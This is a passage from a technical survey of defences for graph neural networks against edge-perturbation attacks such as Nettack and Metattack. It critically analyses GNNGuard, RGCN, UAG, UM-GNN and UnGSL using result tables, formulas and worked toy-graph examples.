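| | Citeseer | 17.5 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| | arXiv | 23.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| | Proteins | 21.5 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Nettack, via neighbours | Cora | 41.0 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| | Citeseer | 43.5 | 67.5 | 74.5 |
| | arXiv | 54.5 | 62.0 | 72.5 |
| | Proteins | 47.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Metattack | Cora | 57.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| | Citeseer | 60.1 | 66.8 | 68.1 |
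| | arXiv | 41.0 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| | Proteins | 48.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 |

Zhang and Zitnik state in their abstract that GNNGuard outperforms existing defences by 15.3% on average. This figure is the mean lead over the best earlier defence, in percentage points, for direct Nettack attacks only. The lead ranges from 1 to 30 points across the 20 combinations of GNN and dataset. The mean lead is about 9 points for attacks through neighbours and 1.8 for Metattack. Zhang and Zitnik write that GNNGuard beat the other defences in 19 of the 20 Metattack comparisons, but their full table shows 17.

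Zhang and Zitnik also write that GNNGuard restores accuracy under direct attack to roughly its level without an attack. For the targeted attacks, this compares two different groups of nodes. The accuracy they give for unattacked graphs, such as 82.6% for the GCN on Cora, is an average over the test set, whereas the model classified all 40 targets correctly before the attack. A fairer reference would be close to 100%, or about 90% if retraining alone causes some errors, as it did in the 2018 Nettack experiment. Compared with that, 70.5% on Cora is a large but incomplete recovery. On the protein network, they turned the task into balanced yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score 50%. Under direct attack, none of the five GNNs reached 50%, even with GNNGuard.

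GNNGuard's benefit against Metattack depends on how many edges the attack changes. With 5% of Cora's edges changed, the defence raised the GCN's accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.6%, but with 25% changed, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9%. On clean graphs, adding GNNGuard changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.6 points.

Zhang and Zitnik also describe an attack on one arXiv paper, which is about internet technology and had four citations. A GIN trained on the clean graph predicted the correct topic with a probability of 0.536. Nettack added four false links between the paper and papers on artificial intelligence, and the retrained GIN predicted artificial intelligence with a probability of 0.201, the highest among 40 topics. With GNNGuard, the GIN again predicted internet technology, with a probability of 0.489.

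### The ablation

To measure how much pruning and memory each contribute, Zhang and Zitnik removed them one at a time and repeated the direct attack on the arXiv network. The table gives percentage accuracy on the targets.

| GNN | No defence | Without pruning | Without memory | Full GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 23.5 | 35.0 | 40.5 | 42.5 |
| GAT | 21.0 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 52.0 |
| GIN | 31.5 | 54.0 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
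| JK-Net | 33.5 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| GraphSAINT | 24.5 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 37.5 |

Similarity weights and memory give a considerable improvement even without pruning. Pruning adds 10.4 points on average, and memory adds 2.4. The evidence for memory is thin, because each figure comes from only 200 predictions (40 targets in each of five runs). Its one-point gain on JK-Net amounts to two predictions. Zhang and Zitnik also report that results varied less between runs when memory was used.

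A reviewer had suggested that memory might be unnecessary without pruning, since its purpose is to smooth the changes that pruning causes. The table cannot settle this because no row leaves out both memory and pruning. It is also unclear how the pruning result relates to the released code, which disables the learned step and uses a fixed cut-off that the paper does not mention.

### Comparing structural roles on heterophilous graphs

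If linked nodes usually differ in class and features, GNNGuard gives genuine edges low weights. For such graphs, Zhang and Zitnik propose comparing the two nodes' structural roles instead. They describe each node by a graphlet degree vector, which counts how often the node occupies each of the 73 orbits that GOttack also uses. The cosine similarity of the two vectors replaces $s_{uv}^k$, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

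They tested this version on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes and 3,200 edges, made of a cycle with small house-shaped subgraphs attached. The nodes have no features, and each node's class is one of six structural roles. After direct Nettack attacks, the five undefended GNNs scored 32.5% to 45.0%. GNN-SVD, the best of the earlier defences, raised the scores to 59.5% to 65.0%, and GNNGuard raised them to 71.5% to 77.5%. The paper reports a 19.2% lead over the strongest rival, but this is the relative increase from 65.0% to 77.5%. The lead is 12.5 percentage points, the unit used for the 15.3% figure.

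The test suits the method unusually well because the defence compares the property that defines the classes. In many real heterophilous graphs, the classes do not correspond to structural roles. The defender also has to know which kind of similarity to use before seeing an attack. The NeurIPS meta-review of *GNNGuard* (2020) noted that the new version still relied on an assumption about the graph, although not all the reviewers considered this a serious fault.

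Unlike node features, structural similarity can change when an attacker inserts an edge, because the edge alters the orbit counts of both its ends and of nearby nodes. A careful attacker could choose edges that make the target's structural role resemble that of its new neighbours.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

Zhang and Zitnik's published experiments used only transfer attacks, like those in the tests of the Jaccard filter, and none was designed against GNNGuard. One NeurIPS reviewer of *GNNGuard* (2020) called this the paper's main weakness, since attackers who know a heuristic defence can often break it easily. The reviewer suggested three ways to attack GNNGuard: reward Metattack for linking similar nodes, change the features so that inserted edges look normal, or compute the meta-gradient through the defended model.

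Zhang and Zitnik tried the simplest of these during peer review, by adding the cosine similarity of two nodes to the score that Metattack gives their edge. Under this attack on Cora, a GIN with GNNGuard reached 71.4% accuracy and an undefended GIN reached 65.3%. But ordinary Metattack had reduced the undefended GIN to 58.8%, so the new attack was weaker overall. The published paper does not include it. Mujkanovic and colleagues later found that attacks optimised against GNNGuard removed much of its reported advantage. Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard was the most effective of the defences they tested on homophilous graphs when the attacker did not know about it.

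## Robust GCN and UAG: giving uncertain nodes less weight

Robust GCN (RGCN) and the uncertainty-aware attention graph neural network (UAG) estimate how uncertain the model is about each node and give a node's messages less weight as that uncertainty rises. They assess one node at a time, whereas the Jaccard filter and GNNGuard compare the two nodes at the ends of an edge. RGCN and UAG both assume that an attack makes the affected nodes harder to classify, so high uncertainty is a warning sign.

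### Model uncertainty and data uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters. When there are few training labels, many parameter values fit them about equally well, and more labels would narrow the choice. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A paper that falls halfway between two subjects stays ambiguous however many labelled papers the model is trained on.

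The law of total variance separates the two. With $Y$ for the label and $W$ for the parameters,

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_W\big(E[Y \mid W]\big) + E_W\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid W)\big]$$

The first term measures how much predictions differ between plausible versions of the model. The second measures how uncertain each version's prediction is, on average. The next table shows a node's probability of belonging to class A under four versions of a model.

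| Probability of A | Mean | Model part | Data part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both nodes have the same average prediction, but more training labels could help only with the first.

Inserted edges seem to affect mainly data uncertainty. In *Graph Posterior Network*, Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) changed edges at random. Data uncertainty rose in every model they tested, but the average model uncertainty of their own model stayed constant. They had expected this, because neighbours of different classes send a node conflicting information, while the amount of information stays about the same.

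### RGCN: a mean and a variance for every node

In *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), each node's representation is a normal distribution with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\nu_i$ for every dimension. The intention is that an unusual edge should show up as a larger variance. RGCN works as follows:

1. Two learned matrices turn each node's own features into a mean and a variance. This step involves no neighbours.
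2. Each node gets a weight that falls exponentially with its variance, $\alpha_j = \exp(-\gamma\,\nu_j)$. Each dimension has its own weight, and $\gamma$ was 1 in the main experiments.
3. The network aggregates the means and variances separately.
4. After the last layer, it draws a random sample from each node's distribution, $z_i = \mu_i + \epsilon \odot \sqrt{\nu_i}$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A softmax turns the sample into class probabilities.

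The aggregation in step 3 is

$$\mu_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \tilde N(i)} \frac{\mu_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}}\, W_\mu^{(l)}\Big), \qquad \nu_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \tilde N(i)} \frac{\nu_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)} \odot \alpha_j^{(l)}}{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}\, W_\nu^{(l)}\Big)$$

The variance formula squares the weights because multiplying a random quantity by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$. It also requires the nodes to be independent, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues assume to keep the calculation tractable.

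Training minimises the usual classification loss plus two penalties, one that keeps the first layer's parameters small and one that pulls the first layer's distributions towards a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. In one dimension the second penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \nu - 1 - \ln \nu)$. Without it, the model could shrink all the variances to avoid the sampling noise, which would make the nodes' weights nearly equal.

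On clean graphs, RGCN was about as accurate as a GCN or a GAT. It scored 82.8% on Cora, compared with 81.5% for the GCN and 83.0% for the GAT, and the three were within 0.1 points of each other on Pubmed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues then tested RGCN against random edges, Nettack, and RL-S2V, an evasion attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose edges. In their plots, RGCN's curve lies above those of the GCN and the GAT throughout.

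The targeted tests used only nodes with more than ten links, and the plots for direct Nettack attacks stop at five changes, so the inserted neighbours never outnumbered the genuine ones. All three models still lost accuracy rapidly. The clearest evidence for the weighting itself comes from a test that added random edges to Cora. RGCN did better with the variance weights than without them ($\gamma = 0$), and the gap widened as the number of added edges grew.

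### What RGCN's variances measure

The variance formula does not contain the means, so the variance at t does not reflect any conflict between its neighbours' messages. Adding neighbours even lowers the variance if all nodes have the same degree and variance and the learned matrix leaves the values unchanged. Ignoring the weights, it falls from $\nu/3$ with two neighbours to $\nu/6$ with five, as it would for any average of independent quantities.

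Zhu, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that the average first-layer variance of Nettack's targets rose with the number of changed edges. In the published equations, a node's first-layer variance depends only on its own features and the learned parameters. The attack changed only edges, so the rise must have come from retraining on the attacked graph. In an evasion attack that changed only edges, the first-layer variances would not change, because the parameters stay fixed.

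The differences were also small. All the averages in the plot lie between 0.14 and 0.26, which correspond to weights of about 0.87 and 0.77. If the three inserted nodes in the toy graph have the higher variance, and t, a1 and a2 have the lower one, the weighted sum of scores is 7 × 0.87 − 8 × 0.77. This is still slightly negative, so t stays in class B. Individual nodes and dimensions may differ more than these averages do.

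Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2021), in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, raise three objections to RGCN:

- Its success depends on the choice of prior, since nobody knows in advance how uncertain the graph's structure is.
- Its variances are not calibrated, meaning that nothing ensures they match how often the model is wrong. Shanthamallu and colleagues blame this for RGCN's "only marginal improvements over GCN in practice".
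- It ignores model uncertainty.

They were proposing a rival defence, but the formulas support the first two points. The prior pulls every node's variance towards the same value, and no term in the loss compares a node's variance with its error rate. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports that RGCN classified 10.0% of targets correctly, compared with 6.7% for a GCN, under an adaptive attack on Citeseer with a budget equal to each target's degree.

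### UAG: measuring model uncertainty with dropout

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, criticise RGCN for treating the parameters as fixed and ignoring uncertainty from the graph's links. Their method, UAG, estimates both kinds of uncertainty for each node, then passes them to a separate two-layer GCN that classifies the nodes with adjusted edge weights.

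For model uncertainty, UAG uses Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Normally the whole network is active once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching parts off and repeats the prediction $T$ times. Each run uses a slightly different network, which serves as an approximate sample from the parameter values that fit the training data. UAG multiplies the weights by random switches $B$ that are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise:

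$$W_{uv}^{(k)} = B_{uv}^{(k)} \odot B_u^{(k)} \odot W^{(k)}$$

One switch, $B_{uv}$, turns off a whole edge, and the others turn off single features of a node's message. The model uncertainty is the variance of the predictions $\hat Y_t$ over the runs:

$$U_M = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat Y_t^2 - \Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat Y_t\Big)^2$$

This gives one variance per class, and UAG reduces them to a single number per node.

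The toy graph shows how inserted edges can raise this number. Suppose each edge at t survives a run with probability 0.8 and t's own message always survives. On the clean graph, every run gives class A, because t and both its neighbours have positive scores. Attaching b1, b2 and b3 makes t very uncertain, with about 35% of runs giving class A, 61% giving class B and the rest ending in ties.

The predictions for the inserted neighbours can stay certain. Suppose b1 has two class B neighbours besides its new link to t. Even if a run drops both of those edges and keeps the one to t, the sum at b1 is −3 + 2 = −1, so every run gives class B.

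### UAG: measuring data uncertainty by counting labels

Feng and colleagues base data uncertainty on node diversity, the number of distinct labels near a node. They observed that accuracy fell as diversity rose, both on clean graphs and on graphs in which DICE or Metattack had changed 20% of the edges. They also argue that attacks usually increase diversity by linking nodes of different classes.

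Most labels are unknown, so a two-layer GCN has to predict the diversity. It outputs a label $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for each node, and the variance serves as the data uncertainty $U_D$. Its training loss has two parts:

- For a labelled node, the predicted normal distribution should match one whose mean is the true label and whose variance is the true diversity. To find the diversity, UAG collects the labelled nodes within two links on the clean graph and counts their distinct labels.
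- For unlabelled nodes, the distributions of nearby nodes should be more alike than those of distant ones.

Using both parts worked better than using either alone, but the count is a coarse measure. Feng and colleagues labelled 10% of the nodes for training, so a neighbourhood of ten nodes contains one labelled node on average, and its count will often be 1 however mixed its classes are. The count also doesn't change when an attacker adds a second or third neighbour from the same wrong class.

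The use of the clean graph matters more, because the defender has one under an evasion attack but not under a poisoning attack. With a poisoned graph, the defender would have to count labels on the attacked graph, and the network would learn whatever diversity the attacker had created.

### From node uncertainty to edge weight

UAG converts each kind of uncertainty into a node weight:

$$\text{Att}(u) = \exp(-\zeta\,U_u), \qquad \zeta = \alpha\,\exp\big(-\beta \cdot \text{Range}(U)\big)$$

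$\text{Range}(U)$ is the interquartile range of the uncertainties, the distance between the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the nodes. It makes the penalty milder when uncertainties are widely spread, since some attacks raise uncertainty across the whole graph. Feng and colleagues used $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 2.5$. A larger $\alpha$ or smaller $\beta$ improved accuracy under heavy attack, but extreme values restricted the flow of information too much.

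The weight of an edge is the smaller of the weights of its two ends:

$$\text{Att}^{uv} = \min\big(\text{Att}(u),\, \text{Att}(v)\big)$$

When UAG combines the two kinds of uncertainty, it likewise gives each node the smaller of its two weights. High uncertainty of either kind at either end is therefore enough to weaken an edge.

For example, if the interquartile range of the model uncertainty is 0.05, then $\zeta = 15\,e^{-0.125} \approx 13.2$. A node with uncertainty 0.02 gets a weight of 0.77, and one with uncertainty 0.16 gets 0.12. An edge between them also gets 0.12. At this scale, $\zeta$ only partly corrects for the spread in uncertainty. If every uncertainty doubled, $\zeta$ would fall only to 11.7, and the more uncertain node's weight would drop from 0.12 to 0.02.

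Label counts are larger than variances of probabilities. With the same settings and an interquartile range of one label, a node with one label nearby gets a weight of 0.29 and a node with two gets 0.09. Taking the smaller weight therefore gives the two kinds of uncertainty unequal influence, and in this example the label count would usually determine the weight.

### Tests on random, DICE and Metattack edges

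Feng and colleagues compared UAG with a GCN, a GAT and RGCN on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, using random edges, DICE and Metattack as attacks. UAG was more accurate than RGCN under all three, but the exact size of its lead is unclear because the results appear only as curves of accuracy against the share of changed edges. The version of UAG with both kinds of uncertainty usually did better than versions with only one. RGCN and the GAT lost a lot of accuracy under DICE, and Feng and colleagues attribute UAG's advantage there to its measure of diversity.

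Random edges and DICE are weak tests, and Feng and colleagues did not adapt the stronger Metattack to UAG.

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that some of the gain may not need uncertainty estimates. They gave edges a constant weight and found that lower constants preserved more accuracy under attack, and that UAG's weights moved towards zero as the number of random edges rose. If a constant weight $w$ applies to the neighbours but leaves t's own message at full strength, the sum at t after the three insertions is $2 - 3w$, and any $w$ below 2/3 keeps t in class A. Comparing UAG with the best constant weight would show how much it helps to know which nodes are uncertain. Feng and colleagues present the constant weights as motivation for an adaptive method, since a model on a clean graph benefits from stronger edges.

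### An uncertain node is not a suspicious edge

UAG's formulas imply that it can miss suspicious edges, because it measures the uncertainty of individual nodes and not how the two ends of an edge relate. If t, a1 and b1 are equally certain, the edges t–a1 and t–b1 get the same weight, although only one joins nodes of the same class. A confidently classified node of the wrong class therefore sends its message almost undiminished. These experiments did not examine this limit.

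Stadler and colleagues describe the same situation without an attacker. A node can have high data uncertainty when its neighbours each have low uncertainty but belong to different classes. An attack on t produces this pattern, with high uncertainty at t and low uncertainty at the inserted neighbours.

The next table applies UAG's rule to the toy graph after the three insertions. As in the example above, a certain node has weight 0.77 and an uncertain one has weight 0.12. The rule also applies to each node's message to itself, which gets that node's own weight.

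| Uncertain nodes | Weight of t's own message | Weight of a1, a2 | Weight of b1, b2, b3 | Weighted sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.77 | B |
| t | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.12 | B |
| a1, a2 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.77 | −4.02 | B |
| b1, b2, b3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 4.43 | A |

If t is less certain than all its neighbours, t's weight is the smaller one on every edge. The rule then multiplies the whole sum by 0.12. This brings the sum closer to zero but cannot change its sign, so t stays misclassified even though the defence identified the right node.

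Data uncertainty does no better here. Suppose the defender knows all the labels and counts them correctly on the attacked graph. Both classes are now within two links of t, a1 and b1, because each reaches the others through t. All six nodes have a count of 2, so every edge at t gets the same weight.

UAG does help t if the inserted neighbours are less certain than t. This can happen because Nettack tends to choose nodes with few links, and a single link to another class can have a large effect on such a node. But an attacker who knows the defence could choose more certain neighbours. In the toy graph, the nodes with the most class B words do the most damage and are also the easiest to classify, so this restriction would not weaken the attack.

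The weighting is better suited to protecting t's neighbours. The edge between t and a1 has a weight of 0.12 in both directions, so a1 receives little of t's corrupted representation in the next layer. This fits the stated aim of both RGCN and UAG, to stop an attack from spreading beyond the attacked nodes. The weighting should also help against Nettack's indirect attacks. If the attacker links class B nodes to a1 instead of t, a1 becomes uncertain and its messages to t lose weight. With UAG, t then receives less information from a genuine neighbour, but also less of the false information that came through it. In a global attack, limiting the spread can raise overall accuracy even if the directly attacked nodes remain misclassified.

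Keeping t's own message at full strength would also protect t, because the weight of 0.12 on its five edges is far below the 2/3 at which t's label flips. But it would still not separate the false edges from the genuine ones.

### Adding a comparison between the two ends

A later design combines node uncertainty with a score for each pair of nodes. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network*, object that UAG looks at only one scale of the graph, so it cannot turn to the wider community when a node's immediate neighbours are misleading. They also object that UAG does not carry uncertainty from one layer to the next. Their model, HU-GNN, groups nodes into communities and estimates uncertainty for nodes, communities and the graph as a whole. In the first layer, the weight of the message from node $j$ to node $i$ is

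$$m_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(a^\top[\tilde h_i \oplus \tilde h_j]\big)\,\exp(-u_j)}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp\big(a^\top[\tilde h_i \oplus \tilde h_k]\big)\,\exp(-u_k)}$$

Here $\tilde h_i$ is the node's transformed representation and $u_j$ is the sender's uncertainty. The first factor is a learned attention score for the pair, so two equally certain neighbours can get different weights. The formula includes only the sender's uncertainty, so an uncertain target does not weaken all its edges equally.

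HU-GNN recalculates each node's uncertainty from the average squared distance between its representation and its neighbours', so disagreement with neighbours raises uncertainty directly, unlike in RGCN's variance formula. But the suggested implementation keeps $u$ between 0 and 1, so the factor $\exp(-u_j)$ can give one neighbour's message at most 2.72 times the weight of another's. Any larger difference has to come from the learned attention, which is subject to Tang and colleagues' objection to learned attention under poisoning.

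### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* lists UAG among the defences that weight edges with a probabilistic model, but attacks only RGCN from that group. No one seems to have published an adaptive test of UAG.

The closest evidence comes from attacks on confidence. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, change the edges at a node so that a GCN becomes more or less confident about it while its predicted label stays the same. Their attacker has full access to the model and can change only edges connected to the target. To lower confidence, the attack searches for edges that bring the class probabilities closer to equal:

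1. Compute the gradient of the divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution.
2. Lower the score of any edge that seems likely to change the predicted label.
3. Keep several of the best candidate graphs, not just one, and continue from each.
4. If the label does change, switch to a loss that restores it.

In a test on 100 targets, this attack lowered confidence by 0.36 without changing any labels. Random changes to the target's edges lowered it by 0.24, so even an attacker with little skill could reduce confidence considerably. The opposite attack raised confidence close to 1.

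Against a defence like UAG, an attacker could make a class B node look more certain before linking it to t, or make a genuine neighbour look less certain than t so that the defence discounts its messages. Either approach would use edges that the attacker could otherwise attach directly to t. Dang and colleagues measured the confidence of a GCN's final prediction, whereas UAG uses variance under dropout and a predicted label count, so it is still unclear how easily an attacker could manipulate UAG's measures.

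## UM-GNN and UnGSL: uncertainty in distillation and in learned graphs

RGCN and UAG use uncertainty to weaken messages on the attacked graph. The uncertainty-matching GNN (UM-GNN) uses uncertainty to train a second network that ignores edges, and uncertainty-aware graph structure learning (UnGSL) uses it to re-weight a graph that the model has learned.

### UM-GNN: a GNN that trains a features-only network

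Shanthamallu and colleagues proposed UM-GNN in the same paper that raised their three objections to RGCN. It trains two networks at once. M is an ordinary two-layer GCN, and F is a three-layer network whose only input is a node's own features. F learns by distillation, which means it is trained to reproduce M's predictions. After training, the defender classifies every node with F alone.

The two networks share one loss:

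$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{ce} + 0.3\,\mathcal L_m + 0.001\,\mathcal L_s, \qquad \mathcal L_m = \sum_i \beta_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_i \,\|\, F_i\big)$$

- $\mathcal L_{ce}$ is the usual cross-entropy between M's predictions and the known labels.
- $\mathcal L_m$ measures how far F's prediction for each node is from M's. It covers all nodes, with or without a label, and $\beta_i$ is supposed to be smaller where M is uncertain.
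- $\mathcal L_s$ pulls F's predictions slightly towards equal probabilities, in case the false edges have made M overconfident.

F learns from the labels only through M. It has a prediction to imitate for each of Cora's 2,708 papers, whereas an ordinary features-only network trains on 140 labels. Shanthamallu and colleagues report that the ordinary network's accuracy is 55.1% on Cora, 46.5% on Citeseer and 71.4% on Pubmed.

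A features-only prediction can do considerably better than this if the graph is used in training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, trained one shared classifier on features averaged over zero to eight steps of the graph. Given unaveraged features, it correctly classified 71.9% of test papers on Cora, 64.0% on Citeseer and 76.5% on Pubmed.

UM-GNN estimates M's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. It averages M's scores over several runs, turns the average into class probabilities $p$, and takes their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Shanthamallu and colleagues call the result model uncertainty, but the entropy of an average also includes data uncertainty.

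### The printed weight is the wrong way round

The weight in the distillation loss is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\exp(-\alpha_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-\alpha_j)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \log\frac{1}{1+\text{Unc}(v_i)}$$

The minus sign and the reciprocal cancel, so $\exp(-\alpha_i) = 1 + \text{Unc}(v_i)$, and the most uncertain nodes get the largest weights, the opposite of what the text below the formula describes. Shanthamallu and colleagues printed the same formula in the preprint and the conference version. Setting $\alpha_i = \log(1+\text{Unc}(v_i))$ would make the formula match the text, but it is unclear from either version which weights the experiments used.

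The mistake may have little effect because the weights vary little. Cora has seven classes, so entropy cannot exceed $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$, and no node can have more than 2.95 times the weight of another in either version.

Suppose five class A nodes in the toy graph, including t, have identical words. F has to give all five the same prediction, and the weighted average of M's five predictions minimises $\mathcal L_m$. After the attack, M gives t a 0.4 probability of class A and each of the others 0.9.

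| Weights | F's probability of class A for t |
|---|---|
| As printed | 0.78 |
| Equal | 0.80 |
| As described in the text | 0.82 |

F classifies t correctly in all three cases because M's correct predictions for similar nodes outnumber its error on t. Even if M gave t only a 0.1 probability of class A, F would still give it 0.74. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from distillation itself. On real data, each paper has its own combination of words, so a flexible enough network could also learn M's mistake about t. Shanthamallu and colleagues do not report a test with equal weights, which would show how much the uncertainty estimate adds.

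### Results against poisoned graphs

Shanthamallu and colleagues compared UM-GNN with a GCN, a GAT and RGCN under four global attacks, with 20 trials at each noise level. They plotted the accuracies as curves and stated the gains in the text.

| Attack | Budget, as a share of existing edges | Stated gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 10–100% | 5–10% |
| DICE | 10–100% | up to about 15% (Citeseer) |
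| Metattack | 1–10% | 3–5% |
| Projected gradient | 1–10% | 1–2% |

The gains are smallest against the two attacks that optimise their edges. This may be partly because their smaller budgets left less damage to repair. The design may also limit the gains, because Metattack works mainly by corrupting the weights a GCN learns. M then misinterprets words across the whole graph, which leaves F with few correct predictions to offset the wrong ones.

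The features-only accuracies are a useful minimum for judging any defence, although Shanthamallu and colleagues describe them as trivial. A model that scores below 55.1% on Cora would be more accurate if it ignored the links. UM-GNN has to beat that figure to justify training M at all, but the stated gains are relative to other GNNs, so they do not show by how much it does.

The largest gain came from a targeted test with a gradient attack called FGA. The test covered 100 nodes that a GCN had classified correctly, and the attack made as many changes for each node as the node had links. The table shows the percentage of these nodes that each model misclassified.

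| Model | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78 | 73 |
| GAT | 71 | 74 |
| RGCN | 73 | 76 |
| UM-GNN | 21 | 23 |

Each attack changed only one target's edges, so M's predictions for the rest of the graph barely changed, and the attack had little effect on what F learned from M. The 21% on Cora therefore mostly measures how often F misclassifies a paper from its words alone.

Edges that an attacker adds after training cannot affect F. For the same reason, F cannot benefit from genuine links that appear later. An attacker who can edit a node's features can still change its predicted label. Where nodes have no features, Shanthamallu and colleagues suggest using a GNN for F as well, but new edges could then affect it.

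The UM-GNN paper calls its projected gradient test effectively white-box, because the attacker's surrogate has the same architecture as M. But the attack does not take F into account. An attacker who knew about the distillation could try to make M mislabel many nodes that share the target's vocabulary, instead of concentrating on the target.

### UnGSL: directed weights on a learned graph

UM-GNN does not change M's edges. Graph structure learning (GSL) instead starts from the given edges and learns a better set along with the classifier. A common approach uses an auxiliary GNN to compute an embedding $E_i$ for every node $i$, then uses the similarity of $E_i$ and $E_j$ as the edge weight $S_{ij}$.

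Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Structure Learning*, object to this because similarity does not indicate whether a neighbour's information is good, and because a symmetric weight makes an ambiguous node influence a clear one as much as the reverse. In a preliminary test, they removed some of each node's highest-entropy neighbours from the graphs that GRCN, a GSL method, had learned on Cora and Citeseer. A GCN was more accurate on the pruned graphs.

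UnGSL is an addition to existing GSL methods:

1. Train the chosen method once and record the entropy $u_j$ of every node's predicted class probabilities.
2. Turn the entropy into a confidence, $e^{-u_j}$. This is 1 for a certain prediction, 1/2 for an even split between two classes and 1/7 for an even split between seven.
3. Give every node $i$ its own threshold $\varepsilon_i$, starting from a random value between 0 and 1.
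4. Train the method again with adjusted edge weights, and learn the thresholds at the same time.

The adjusted weight is

$$\hat S_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\psi\big(e^{-u_j} - \varepsilon_i\big), \qquad \psi(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\tau}{1+e^{-x}} & x \ge 0 \\[1.5ex] \beta & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat S_{ij}$ applies to the message that node $i$ receives from node $j$. Han and colleagues set $\tau = 2$ and tuned $\beta$ between 0.001 and 1. If $\varepsilon_i$ stays between 0 and 1, UnGSL multiplies the weight of a neighbour above the threshold by between 1 and 1.46, and the weight of one below it by $\beta$.

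The weight depends on the sender's entropy and the receiver's threshold, so it can differ between the two directions of an edge. Suppose node c has an entropy of 0.1 and node d an entropy of 1.2, which gives confidences of 0.90 and 0.30. With both thresholds at 0.5 and $\beta = 0.4$, d receives c's messages at 1.2 times the original weight, and c receives d's at 0.4 times. UAG would use the same weight in both directions, so it would also cut d off from c's messages, which could help d.

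Directed weights can also limit the spread of an attack. If the inserted edges make t uncertain, its neighbour a1 receives weaker messages from t, while t still receives a1's messages at full strength or more.

### The bound on entropy

Han and colleagues support the method with a proof that uncertain neighbours make a node uncertain. They assume a linear classifier with row-normalised averaging and scores between −1 and 1. They also replace the softmax with a simpler rule, which adds 1 to every score and divides by the total. A node's class probabilities after aggregation are then a weighted average of the probabilities that its neighbours (including itself) had before. A mixture of distributions has at least the average entropy of its parts, so

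$$u_i \ge \sum_{j \in \tilde N(i)} \eta_j\, u'_j, \qquad \eta_j = \frac{\hat A_{ij}\sum_k (O'_{jk}+1)}{\sum_{m \in \tilde N(i)} \hat A_{im}\sum_k (O'_{mk}+1)}$$

where $u'_j$ is the entropy of node $j$ before aggregation, $O'_{jk}$ is its score for class $k$, and the weights $\eta_j$ add up to 1. Plots for Cora, Citeseer and Flickr, a social network, show a strong correlation between a node's entropy after aggregation and the average entropy of its neighbours.

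This is only a lower bound, and it is least informative during an attack because it ignores the disagreement between confident neighbours that a cross-class edge causes. Suppose that t, a1 and a2 each have a 0.95 probability of class A, that b1, b2 and b3 each have a 0.95 probability of class B, and that all six count equally at t. Each has an entropy of 0.20, so the bound is also 0.20. But their average is an even split between the classes, whose entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes.

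Low entropy also does not imply a correct label. If the attacker then deletes the links to a1 and a2, the entropy at t falls to 0.59 and the model favours class B.

### Gains on ordinary graphs

Han and colleagues added UnGSL to six GSL methods and tested them on up to seven datasets. Accuracy rose in all 37 combinations of method and dataset for which they report results. They report an average relative gain of 2.07%, but in percentage points the mean gain is 1.3 and the median 0.8. The three largest gains, of 4.3 to 8.3 points, were all on heterophilous graphs.

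They also tested simpler versions of UnGSL with GRCN. One replaces the learned thresholds with a rule that treats the same fixed share of every node's neighbours as uncertain. Another makes the final weights symmetric. The table gives percentage accuracy. In the Roman-empire dataset, only 5% of edges join nodes of the same class.

| Version | Cora | Citeseer | Roman-empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRCN alone | 84.7 | 72.5 | 44.3 |
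| Fixed share of uncertain neighbours | 85.2 | 73.2 | 44.7 |
| Symmetric weights | 85.0 | 73.7 | 52.3 |
| Full UnGSL | 85.8 | 73.9 | 52.5 |

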